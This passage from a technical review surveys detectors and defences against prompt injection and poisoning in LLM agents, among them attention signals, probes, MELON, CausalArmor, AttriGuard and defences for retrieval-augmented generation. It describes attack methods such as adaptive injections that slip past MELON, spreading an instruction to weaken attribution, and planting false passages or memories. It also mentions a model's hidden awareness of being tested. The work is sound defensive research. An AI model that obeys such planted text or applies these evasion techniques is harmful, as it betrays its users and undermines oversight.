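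The October tests used different inputs, which helps explain their different results. Gupta and Tembey used single prompts, with one label in front of the task and another in front of the outside content. Kawasaki and Lee used long tool results full of structured records. They also counted every injection as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. In Gupta and Tembey's test, Attention Tracker's AUROC on all attacks, obeyed or resisted, was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. If the five older models ignored most of the AgentDojo injections, that would explain more of the gap. It probably wouldn't explain all of it, because 0.57 is lower than Attention Tracker scored even on resisted attacks, and attention in many heads moved the wrong way.

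Attention Tracker therefore looks like a fairly good sign of obedience in short prompts with a clear boundary between task and data. Its value in long agent runs is doubtful. Neither test split AgentDojo runs by outcome, which would help settle the question.

Newer models may also have fewer layers to search. Qwen3.6 uses full attention in only one layer out of four, so Gupta and Tembey could search only ten of its layers for suitable heads. They found 19 heads in those layers and 12 in Gemma.

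### Shortcuts in probe tests

A probe is a small classifier on hidden states. Kale and Vishwanath found that position and text length alone can nearly match such probes. This result comes from how the standard test on AgentDojo is built.

In that test, an agent works through a task in several steps, and one of the tool results it reads contains an injection. The moment just after the agent reads the injection is a positive example, and the other moments in the run are negative examples. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable steps and make the tool result longer, so position and length help identify them. Kale and Vishwanath's classifier without hidden states used four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, and its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98. Probes that used hidden states reached 0.97 to 1.00.

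They then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task with no injection. The seven numbers fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications they had trained on. The probes had learned something about injections, but at the default threshold they also flagged 80% of the clean twins.

The remedy was to add harmless cases that matched the attacks. Clean twins share an attack's position, and look-alikes share its formatting but carry a harmless notice. The table shows how much each addition helped in familiar applications, as medians over six models. All rows use the same classifier, which did slightly better than the standard probe even without the added cases. The last column covers ordinary requests to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. No classifier had seen such requests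 in training.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Standard and clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Standard and both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each addition mainly removes one shortcut, so the probe has to be trained on both. A probe that flags a quarter of harmless requests would still flag too many to be used for blocking emails. Kale and Vishwanath instead suggest using it as a first filter that passes suspicious tool results to a slower check, such as another language model. They project that if 1% of tool results contained attacks, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million results to the slower check, while a probe trained on all their additions would send 74,000.

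The gain is less clear in applications the probe was not trained on. It flagged only 6% of clean twins there, but caught just 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the two probes caught 82% and 80% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

Hidden states did not give a consistent advantage over the text either. Kale and Vishwanath used the same matched cases to train a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the tool result. In new applications, with the old threshold, this classifier caught 38% of successful attacks and the hidden-state probe caught 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's traffic, the classifier caught 87% and the probe caught 74%.

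These probes all learned from labelled attacks, but the matched cases contain no attacks, so those cases can also test a label-free detector. A defender could run Attention Tracker on clean emails that are padded to the length of the injected ones or that have a harmless notice where the injection would be. Gupta and Tembey used clean prompts with the same outer layout as the attacks but different content. They acknowledge that differences in wording, length, source or type of attack may partly explain the scores of Attention Tracker and the other two methods that ranked obeyed attacks higher.

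### RAP-ID

Combining attention with other signals might reduce the false alarms. *RAP-ID* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that an injection has to imitate the authority of a system prompt and draw attention away from the real one. RAP-ID calculates three quantities for each token $i$ while the model reads the prompt.

Directive likeness measures how much a token resembles a system prompt inside the model. Each attention head computes a key vector for every token (the $k_j$ in the attention formula). Yang and colleagues average these vectors over 50 ordinary system prompts to get a reference vector $c$, and define

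$$\mathrm{DL}_i = \max(0,\ \cos(k_i, c) - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a small margin, 0.04 for Qwen3-8B.

Counterfactual gain, $\mathrm{CG}_i$, is the token's attention to the user's input divided by its attention to the system prompt. Despite the name, it involves no second run with a changed input.

Policy conflict, $\mathrm{PC}_i$, measures whether the model has become more likely to produce any of about 2,000 listed risky words on subjects such as violence, hate and hacking. A sudden rise in that probability counts four times as much as the probability itself.

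The score for a token is

$$S_i = 25 \cdot \mathrm{DL}_i \cdot \log(1 + \mathrm{CG}_i) + \mathrm{PC}_i$$

and RAP-ID flags the input if its highest-scoring token exceeds a threshold, which is 0.566 for Qwen3-8B. Take a token with a cosine of 0.06 that gives four times as much attention to the user's input as to the system prompt. Its directive likeness is 0.02, and the first term is $25 \times 0.02 \times \log 5 \approx 0.80$, enough for an alarm. With a cosine of 0.04 or less, the first term is zero however far attention has shifted. This is meant to spare ordinary inputs that attract attention but do not resemble a system prompt.

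RAP-ID trains no weights, but it needs the 50 system prompts, the word list and two sets of examples for choosing its settings. One set contains ordinary conversations and the other harmful questions that a model should refuse. RAP-ID therefore uses labelled examples of another kind of misuse, though no labelled injections.

On Qwen3-8B, RAP-ID flagged 1.4% and 2.4% of inputs in two collections of harmless requests, while Attention Tracker flagged 62% and 49%. One likely reason for the higher rates is that the harmless inputs were themselves instructions from a user, which the model should attend to. RAP-ID caught 99% of the attacks from BIPIA and 73% of those from a collection of short language tasks.

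It caught only 26% of the attacks from InjecAgent, where the attacker wants the agent to use a tool. Yang and colleagues found that most of its misses were very short commands, such as a single polite line asking the assistant to unlock the front door. They argue that restricting tool calls is a better defence against such commands. They may be right, but these commands are among the more dangerous ones an agent can receive. A request to forward last month's bank statements also doesn't mention violence or hacking, so policy conflict would add little in the email example.

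The ratio in counterfactual gain also treats everything outside the system prompt as the user's input. An email assistant would have to measure the worker's request separately from the emails, because otherwise an ordinary request would also raise the ratio. RAP-ID's results on deepset varied between models, with an AUROC of 0.876 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 to 0.76 for three models from other families. Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on the same collection in Kawasaki and Lee's test.

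### Reading hidden states as words

A score alone gives the defender no explanation. Some newer tools translate a model's hidden states into readable words. When the model reads an invoice, for example, those words might refer to fraud even if its summary doesn't mention it.

One such tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. A hidden state in a middle layer is hard to read because the model turns only its final layer into words. The lens estimates how a change at layer $\ell$ would, on average, alter the final layer:

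$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and the average runs over many prompts, tokens $t$ and tokens $t'$ at or after $t$. To read a hidden state, the software multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual last step, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are the concepts the model is poised to express. Gupta and Tembey describe an example in which the lens showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had recognised some search results as a prompt injection, although the model did not mention this in its output.

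Computing the lens requires no examples of attacks, and Gupta and Tembey used 1,000 ordinary prompts. A defender could set an alarm for a few words, such as "fraud" or "injection", without any labels. But the J-lens detector in their comparison was a classifier trained on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, with features based on many such words. It also used the first 20 tokens of the model's response, so it couldn't flag an injection until the model had started to answer. The lens can reveal suspicion only if the model represents it internally, and even with the labels and response tokens, the detector was close to chance on the injections that Gemma obeyed.

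According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the original lens is noisy because it gives equal weight to every position in its average, including some that contribute mostly noise. Their J++ lens sorts hidden states into clusters, estimates a separate $J_\ell$ for each, and learns weights that largely discard the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original did, but they present this as an early result and report no test on injections in the update.

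Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, produces whole descriptions of hidden states. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that, during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed the model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

Anthropic already uses internal signals in many products. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, cited by Kale and Vishwanath, reports that it runs injection probes on tool results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for text monitors to find. The update is mainly about catching a model's own misbehaviour.

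## Re-running the agent to find what caused an action

Attention takes little compute to measure, but it is an indirect sign of what influenced a model's answer, and reading it requires white-box access. A more direct test, called a counterfactual re-run, is to remove or change part of the input and run the model again. If the model proposes the same action without the user's request, the request was probably not the reason for it.

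On Monday, the email assistant drafts three replies because the worker asked for them. If we re-run the model on the same emails without that request, it has little reason to draft anything. On Tuesday, the assistant searches for bank statements because of an instruction in the supplier's email. If we re-run it without the worker's request, it will probably still search because the instruction is still there, but it won't search if we remove the email.

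Three defences use this difference to detect injections. MELON hides the user's request, CausalArmor removes the request and each tool result in turn, and AttriGuard keeps the request but rewrites outside text so that it no longer reads as a command. All three check a tool call after the agent proposes it and before the software executes it. They therefore look for injections that the model follows, so an injection it ignores need not interrupt the user's task.

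### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a successful injection makes the user's task nearly irrelevant to the next action. With $T_u$ for the task, $A$ for past actions and $O'$ for tool results that include an injection,

$$\Pr(A_t \mid T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O'_{1:t-1}) \approx \Pr(A_t \mid O'_{1:t-1})$$

MELON tests for this at every step:

1. The agent reads its normal context and proposes one or more tool calls.
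2. The software builds a masked context. It replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction, drops the agent's past actions and merges all tool results into one block. The neutral instruction asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The same model reads the masked context. The software adds any tool calls it proposes to a cache, which also holds those from earlier masked runs.
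4. An embedding model turns each call into a vector. If a call from the normal run has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any cached call, the software stops the agent.

The neutral instruction is needed because a model that receives only tool results tends to make up arbitrary calls. The cache is needed because the same call can occur at different steps in the two runs, so a step-by-step comparison would miss the match. On Tuesday, the assistant might draft the three replies before looking for the statements, while in the masked run it has no replies to draft and acts on the paragraph at once.

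The exact threshold hardly matters, since attack success on the hardest attack template stayed at about 1% for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. It matters much more that MELON compares only the tool calls. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the text the model writes around its calls, attack success rose to 17%, because that text differs between the runs even when the calls agree.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, four fixed attack templates succeeded 16% of the time on average without a defence and 0.24% with MELON. When there was no attack, MELON lowered the share of user tasks completed from 80% to 68%. It also roughly doubles the cost of model calls, although the two runs can happen in parallel. Later tests by He and colleagues confirmed the low attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on Llama-3.3-70B MELON reduced attack success only from 15.5% to 10.5%. Zhu and colleagues had reported 1.3% on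 that model, with a partly different set of attacks.

### The conditions of MELON's guarantee

The paper's subtitle calls the defence provable. The proof covers an extended version with $n$ different neutral instructions, which averages the $n$ similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Let $\mu_B$ be the expected score for a benign action and $\mu_V$ the expected score for an injected one. If $\mu_B < \theta < \mu_V$, then

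$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le e^{-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2}, \qquad \Pr(\text{miss}) \le e^{-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2}$$

Suppose the expected score is 0.3 for benign actions and 0.7 for injected ones, and the threshold lies halfway between them. With 100 neutral instructions, both bounds are then $e^{-8}$, or about 0.034%. (The paper prints 0.018% for the same numbers, which does not follow from its formula.)

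This would take 100 extra runs at every step, whereas the version in the experiments used one. The bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which also requires the scores to be independent. Scores from a hundred neutral instructions to the same model may not be, because text that misleads the model in one masked run may mislead it in most of the others.

The most important condition is $\mu_V > \theta$. It requires the masked runs to usually repeat the attacker's action, which an adaptive attacker tries to prevent. If the attacker brings the expected score below the threshold, the guarantee no longer applies, and adding more runs makes a miss more likely.

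### Injections that work only in the real run

Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search for injections that get past the MELON defence on Llama-3.3-70B. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the search had no information about the defence, and 95% when the model writing them had information from MELON's paper and code. People in a red-teaming contest found another 69 successful injections. A similar search by He and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 82% of cases within 200 attempts per case, and in 90% within 500.

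MELON fails here for much the same reason as the known-answer test. The two runs contain different requests, so the same text can take effect in one and not in the other. An attacker can aim for this, but a search also finds such text by accident, as the 76% shows. One likely reason is that many injections present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, which is less persuasive when the context contains no such task. Keeping the neutral instruction secret would therefore not help much.

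### CausalArmor

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each part of the context contributed to an action. To save time, it checks only privileged actions, which can do damage, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code. It treats each tool result as one untrusted span.

The method is leave-one-out attribution. For a proposed action $Y$, a context $C$ and a part $X$ of that context, the support that $X$ gives to $Y$ is

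$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the context without $X$. The software computes this for the user's request $U$ and for every untrusted span $S$, and divides each result by the number of tokens in $Y$. It flags a span if

$$\frac{\Delta_S(Y)}{|Y|} > \frac{\Delta_U(Y)}{|Y|} - \tau$$

At the default setting, $\tau = 0$, it flags any span that supports the action more than the request does. A larger $\tau$ flags more spans.

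The table gives invented figures for two actions. In the first, the assistant is about to send the bank statements to the attacker. In the second, the worker has asked it to forward the supplier's invoice to an accountant and has typed the accountant's address.

| | Send the statements | Forward the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the full context | −2 | −2 |
| Without the user's request | −2.3 | −9 |
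| Without the supplier's email | −9 | −3 |
| Support from the request | 0.3 | 7 |
| Support from the email | 7 | 1 |
| Email flagged at $\tau = 0$? | Yes | No |

Removing the email makes sending the statements about 1,100 times less likely ($e^7$), while removing the request makes it only 1.35 times less likely ($e^{0.3}$). Dividing by length doesn't change the result at $\tau = 0$, because both scores are for the same action. It matters only when a defender sets a margin that should mean the same for short and long calls.

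Commercial models usually don't let customers compute the probability of a given text, so Kim and colleagues used a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, to score the actions that the main agent proposed. The defender has to run this second model but doesn't need white-box access to the agent. The scoring model can process the full context and all the shortened versions in a single batch. In their tests, scoring models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all of them.

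The software responds to a flag by cleaning up the context instead of stopping the agent. Another language model rewrites the flagged span to remove instructions and keep facts, using the user's request and the proposed tool as guidance. The software also blanks out any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the span, since that reasoning may repeat the attacker's plan in the agent's own words. Without this step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The agent then chooses a new action, which the software executes without a second check.

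Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on 115 retail tasks from DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites the shop's product database as it goes. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. Task completion without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the agent took 1.38 times as long. PIGuard, the trained classifier, held attack success to 5.6% but cut task completion to 55.1%. The attacker could tailor its text to the conversation, but the benchmark's description does not mention feedback from CausalArmor's scores. The test was therefore less demanding than the searches that broke MELON.

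The paper also has a theorem. Suppose that without the suspect spans the agent prefers the right action over any malicious one by a log-probability margin of at least $\beta$, and that the cleaned spans add a further margin of at least $\gamma$. Over $T$ steps with $m$ possible malicious actions,

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \, m \, e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

For ten steps and five malicious actions, a total margin of 8 gives a bound of 1.7%. A margin of 3 gives a bound of 250%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. The theorem holds only if the clean-up has worked, so it does not cover an injection that the scores fail to flag.

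### When several spans share the influence

Leave-one-out attribution underestimates a cause's influence when another cause can produce the same action. Suppose two emails in the inbox carry the same instruction to send the bank statements. The log-probability of sending the statements is −2 in the full context and −2.2 with one email removed, because the other is still there. With both removed, it drops to −9. Each email gets a score of 0.2, less than the request's 0.3, so CausalArmor flags neither, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 7.

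The opposite error occurs when an instruction is split between two emails and the model needs both halves. Removing either email breaks the instruction, so each gets the full score and CausalArmor flags both. Repeating an instruction is therefore a bigger problem for this method than splitting it.

Kim and colleagues concede that an ideal attacker could spread the influence too thinly to detect. They argue that this is hard in natural language, where one passage usually determines the decision, and report that CausalArmor remained effective on AgentDojo against attacks spread over several turns. They suggest scoring groups of spans in future work, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten tool results form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in all. A single extra run without any tool results would catch the two emails in the example, but it would also raise more false alarms, because most honest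 tasks depend on some tool result.

### AttriGuard

Deleting an email removes its facts along with its commands. An honest action may depend on the facts, so He and colleagues designed AttriGuard to weaken only the commands. Ideally, it would measure the control effect of outside text on a tool call $c$ at step $t$,

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability of the call in the real context and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is its probability if outside text still supplied facts but could no longer steer the agent. No one can construct that second context exactly, and commercial models mostly hide their probabilities. AttriGuard therefore rewrites the outside text and checks whether the call still appears.

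The second run, or shadow run, replays the user's request and the agent's past actions exactly and changes only the tool results. If the agent could choose new actions in the shadow run, harmless differences in planning would add up, and after ten steps it might propose unrelated calls in the two runs even without an attack.

**Graded weakening.** A language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the experiments) rewrites each new tool result. Level 1 turns structured data into plain sentences, because agents write tool calls in a similar format and such structures can prompt them to act. Level 2 also turns direct address into reported statements, so "you should send the report" becomes "the text says the report should be sent." Level 3 also weakens claims that one thing requires another, so a payment that the text called necessary for the task becomes one that the text claims is relevant to it.

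**Loose matching.** AttriGuard blocks a proposed call if the shadow run never calls the same tool. It passes the call if the shadow run calls that tool with the same arguments, apart from formatting. If only the arguments differ, a language model compares the proposed call with the shadow run's calls and judges whether it fits the user's request.

On Tuesday, the shadow run contains the worker's request for summaries and drafts, and a report that one email includes a request for bank statements. In that run, the model will probably just draft the replies. The search for statements then has no match in the shadow run, so AttriGuard blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning, and the assistant goes back to its task. The drafts will differ in wording between the two runs, but the judge should pass them.

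He et al. tested variants of AttriGuard with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, against an attack template that spells out the tool calls the attacker wants.

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 12.2% |
| Level 2 (default) | 71% | 0% |
| Level 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Level 2, exact matching only | 65% | 0% |
| Agent works only from the weakened text | 62% | 0% |

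The last row shows why AttriGuard uses the weakened text only for a second run, instead of having the agent work from it. Rewriting can lose details that the agent needs, which does less harm when the text is used only for a check. AttriGuard isn't trained on attacks, but its designers did use them in early experiments of this kind to choose level 2 as the rewriting strength.

With the default settings, attacks using four fixed templates had a 0% success rate on AgentDojo across four models. This excludes 62 of the 944 attack cases, in which the attacker needed no tool call or the user had let outside text make the whole decision. Task completion without an attack fell by about 3% overall, but by roughly 20% for Llama-3.3-70B on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, each of which can trigger a false alarm. A defended run took about three times as long as an undefended one.

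For the adaptive test, He et al. used level 3 and a sample of 61 cases. The attacking model was told how AttriGuard worked and which calls it blocked, and had 200 attempts per case. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts made no difference on Gemini. The Gemini figure is based on only four successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Even 16% is well below the 29.5% the same attack method achieved against PromptArmor on Gemini.

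AttriGuard probably holds up better than MELON because both of its runs contain the user's real request, so an attacker cannot write text that uses the request to tell them apart. Some attacks also included orders to the model that does the rewriting, but these failed. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent open a certain website. Looking something up is a plausible part of many tasks, so the injected text did not have to command anything, and the rewriting had little to weaken. AttriGuard's designers ran this test themselves, and an outside team with more resources might break it more often.

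### Decisions that users delegate to a document

Users often want outside text to influence an action. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to look up the supplier's account number in the company's records and pay the supplier. If the number has ten random digits, a model that can't read the records has about a one in $10^{10}$ chance of producing it, a log-probability of −23. The records therefore get a support score of about 23 for a legitimate payment, more than three times the score of the attacker's paragraph in the earlier example.

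In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They built 24 cases in which the user authorised an action that required a value. Each case had two versions, one where the user typed the value and one where a legitimate tool supplied it, and the action was identical in both. Without CausalArmor's code, they reconstructed its score, the request's support minus the support from untrusted text, and computed it with a Llama model and a Gemma model. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. At $\tau = 0$, the change turned a pass into a flag in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

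On average, this harmless move changed the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one, such as a payment to a different person. Unauthorised actions still scored worse on average, but a threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

The pattern also occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. Among 29 privileged decisions in tasks without attacks, the user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the value, but in only 17% where a tool had to supply it. This may harm CausalArmor less than it seems, because a false alarm triggers a clean-up that is supposed to keep the facts. The small loss of completed tasks on DoomArena is consistent with this. Ahad and colleagues tested only the score, not what the agent does after the clean-up.

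MELON stops the agent outright, so delegation is a bigger problem for it. On GPT-4o it raised nine false alarms in 97 tasks, all when the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks because nobody has checked the instructions. That is fair, but MELON would still stop the agent if the user had written the list.

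AttriGuard is better suited to tasks where the user delegates only part of a decision to a document. In an example from He and colleagues, the user asks the agent to read a web page and then email Alice if it is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language legitimately determines which of the two gets the email, but an attacker who wants an email to go to Carol still has to steer the agent, which AttriGuard can detect. An attacker who wants Bob to get the email only has to change the page's language. When the user delegates the whole decision, there is no excess influence to measure, and the defender has to find out whether the document is genuine.

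In practice, AttriGuard had trouble with cases of this kind too. When Ahad and colleagues ran it on their constructed cases, it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached the judge, because the shadow run had proposed identical calls, which AttriGuard allows automatically.

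The results were better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent finish whole tasks. In 70 runs where outside text conflicted with the user's wishes, the unauthorised outcome occurred 24.3% of the time without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. These runs covered 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting instruction, so they are weak evidence of how AttriGuard would perform against an attacker who adapts. The agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one. The researchers also found, and have since disclosed, a bug in the version they tested. After some blocks, the software did not check the next set of calls, so 18 of 168 privileged calls went through unchecked.

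A defender could add a separate check of what the user authorised. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a defence that links each action to the passages that support it, then tests whether those passages only supply details for the user's task or change the task itself. An account number from the company's records would be a detail, but a new recipient would change the task. Removing any one of the defence's components made attacks succeed more often.

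A language model that reasons about the influential text can also help, but not always. Ahad and colleagues tried one such monitor, AgentWatcher, on the 24 cases. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 21 of the unauthorised actions and 4 of the authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 unauthorised actions and all 24 authorised ones.

### Attacks without a foreign tool call

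Comparing tool calls cannot catch an attack that works without any. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models, and 73% of them worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. The false priority action that Barracuda found in an email summary is one such attack. These attacks are outside the scope that He and colleagues set for AttriGuard, and CausalArmor checks only privileged actions. Another 15% of the 66 attacks got past MELON because the real run used information already in its context, while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again, so the calls did not match.

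Attacks that change only an argument are even harder to detect. If the supplier's email gives a false account number and the assistant copies it into a draft, the tool and the recipient are still what the worker wanted. MELON ignores the text of an email when it compares calls. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so it will also preserve a false account number, and both drafts may well contain it. CausalArmor would give the supplier's email a high score if the assistant sent the draft, but it would give the same score to a supplier's email with the right number.

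*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests such cases with a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 tasks in which the injection replaces a value the agent needs with another of the same type, so checking the type does not reveal the change. Sometimes the agent can check the value only against the source that the attacker may have altered. If a task requires a code repository's identifier, for example, the repository may be the only place to confirm it, and an agent that refused to trust the repository could not do the task.

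## False content in document stores and agent memory

A detector that looks for commands will miss a false account number in a supplier's email, because the email contains no commands and the assistant uses the number as the worker intended. In the test by Geng and colleagues, PromptArmor made no real difference against planted false statements. Perplexity, embedding and hidden-state scores are unlikely to help much either, because a plausible false sentence looks like a true one.

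A defender can notice a false statement only by comparing it with other information, such as other documents, what the model learned in training, or the agent's other memories. These comparisons need no labelled examples of attacks, but they work only if enough of that information is correct.

### Planting a false answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant searches a document store before answering. An encoder turns the question and every document into vectors. A retriever returns the $k$ documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's, and the model uses those documents to answer.

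Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out two conditions that a planted text $P$ has to meet if it is to produce a false answer $R$ to a question $Q$:

$$P \in \text{top-}k(Q), \qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q; P) = R$$

For the attack to work, the retriever has to return the planted text, and the model has to give the false answer when that text is its only context. These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very high in the search but would not answer it. The attack therefore joins a piece of text written for the retriever to one that carries the false claim. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2.7 million texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, although the attacker could neither read the store nor query the retriever. The size of the store gives little protection because the model reads only the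 few texts that the retriever returns. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later presented an effective attack with a single planted text per question.

An agent's memory can work in much the same way. The agent saves each finished task with its reasoning, then retrieves the most similar records as examples for a new task. The AgentPoison attack plants records that take effect when a later request contains a trigger. The attacker has to write to the memory directly and get the trigger into the victim's request.

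Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, needs only a memory that several users share. In their medical example, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a false reason to use another patient's records. The agent repeats that reason in its own reasoning and saves it. The attacker then sends similar requests, gradually shortening the explanation, until the memory holds a record with a normal request and corrupted reasoning. When the victim later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves this record as an example and may fetch the second patient's prescriptions. Across agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, 98.2% of attempts to plant records succeeded, and the attack produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time.

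*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that such an injection looks like a normal write and its later use looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. The agent can also hide the origin of false content by summarising a poisoned document into a note. The note is a genuine summary in the agent's own words, and *MemLineage* (2026) argues that content alone cannot distinguish it from a harmless one. As a defence, MemLineage keeps a signed record of each memory's sources.

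### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents a planted passage from affecting how the model reads the others. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know, and the software combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions it takes a majority vote. For short written answers it extracts keywords and keeps those that appear in at least

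$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

of the answers, where $n$ is the number of passages that produced one. The model then answers again from the surviving keywords alone. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$.

Suppose the worker asks for a supplier's account number and the retriever returns ten passages. Seven genuine invoices give the right number, and three planted ones give the attacker's. The right number wins a majority vote by seven to three. The keyword version is less safe, because its threshold is $\min(0.2 \times 10, 3) = 2$ and both numbers meet it. The model receives them in sorted order, without their counts, and could pick either. With the settings Xiang and colleagues use for long answers, the threshold would be 4, which would exclude the false number, but higher thresholds also remove more keywords from genuine passages.

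Now suppose the supplier is new, and only two honest passages contain its account number. Three passages are planted, and the other five are irrelevant, so the model replies to those five that it doesn't know. The attacker's number wins the vote three to two. With only five answers left to count, the keyword threshold falls to $\min(0.2 \times 5, 3) = 1$, so it removes nothing.

Xiang and colleagues require useful honest passages to outnumber poisoned ones, since otherwise even a person with the same passages could not find the right answer. This requirement can fail even when nearly all of the store is honest, because there may be only two documents that cover the question. An attacker can also choose questions that few documents cover.

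When there are many honest passages, RobustRAG can guarantee some answers even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence. Suppose $k'$ planted passages push the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest ones out of the results. If the leading answer among the remaining honest passages is ahead by more than $k'$ votes, the planted passages cannot change the answer, whatever they say. Seven matching invoices give a lead of seven, which is enough against three planted passages. If two of the seven give an old account number, the lead falls to $5 - 2 = 3$. Three planted passages that repeat the old number would produce a tie, so the guarantee no longer holds.

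On 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages and Mistral-7B as the model, RobustRAG's keyword version answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The guarantee covered 38% of the questions against one planted passage and none against five. In actual attacks with one planted false answer, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from 80% to 15%. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the task and version.

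A vote also favours old facts. If the supplier really does change banks, years of old invoices outvote the first genuine notice. The software could give recent documents more weight, but Xiang and colleagues do not rely on dates because an attacker can manipulate them.

### Passages that are too similar

An attacker who plants several passages for one question often generates them with the same model and the same method, which makes them unusually similar. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use this in the first stage of their defence. It divides the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, a clustering method that chooses groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ to minimise

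$$\sum_{c=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i \in G_c} \lVert e_i - m_c \rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of passage $i$ and $m_c$ is the average embedding of its group. An unusually tight group is suspicious.

K-means always produces two groups, even if no passage is poisoned, so TrustRAG also measures the word overlap within a group. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the overlap is low, the group's passages are probably not poisoned, and TrustRAG keeps them.

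This check looks for the tighter group, not the smaller one, so it can work even when most of the passages are planted. It needs at least two planted passages, however. Zhou and colleagues designed the first stage to leave a single planted passage in place for the second stage to handle.

An attacker can also make the passages less alike. Each one still has to be close to the question, but they don't have to be very close to each other. If two passages each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the question, their similarity to each other can be as low as $2c^2 - 1$, which is 0.28 for $c = 0.8$. Legitimate passages also have to be close to the question, so most of the similarity that distinguishes the attacker's passages comes from how the attacker wrote them. Writing each passage with a different model and in a different style should reduce this similarity.

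Legitimate passages can also be near-copies of each other. Newspapers reprint the same agency report, and a supplier sends the same change-of-bank letter to every department. News of a change often spreads through copies of one announcement, so a similarity filter could delete the only passages that are up to date.

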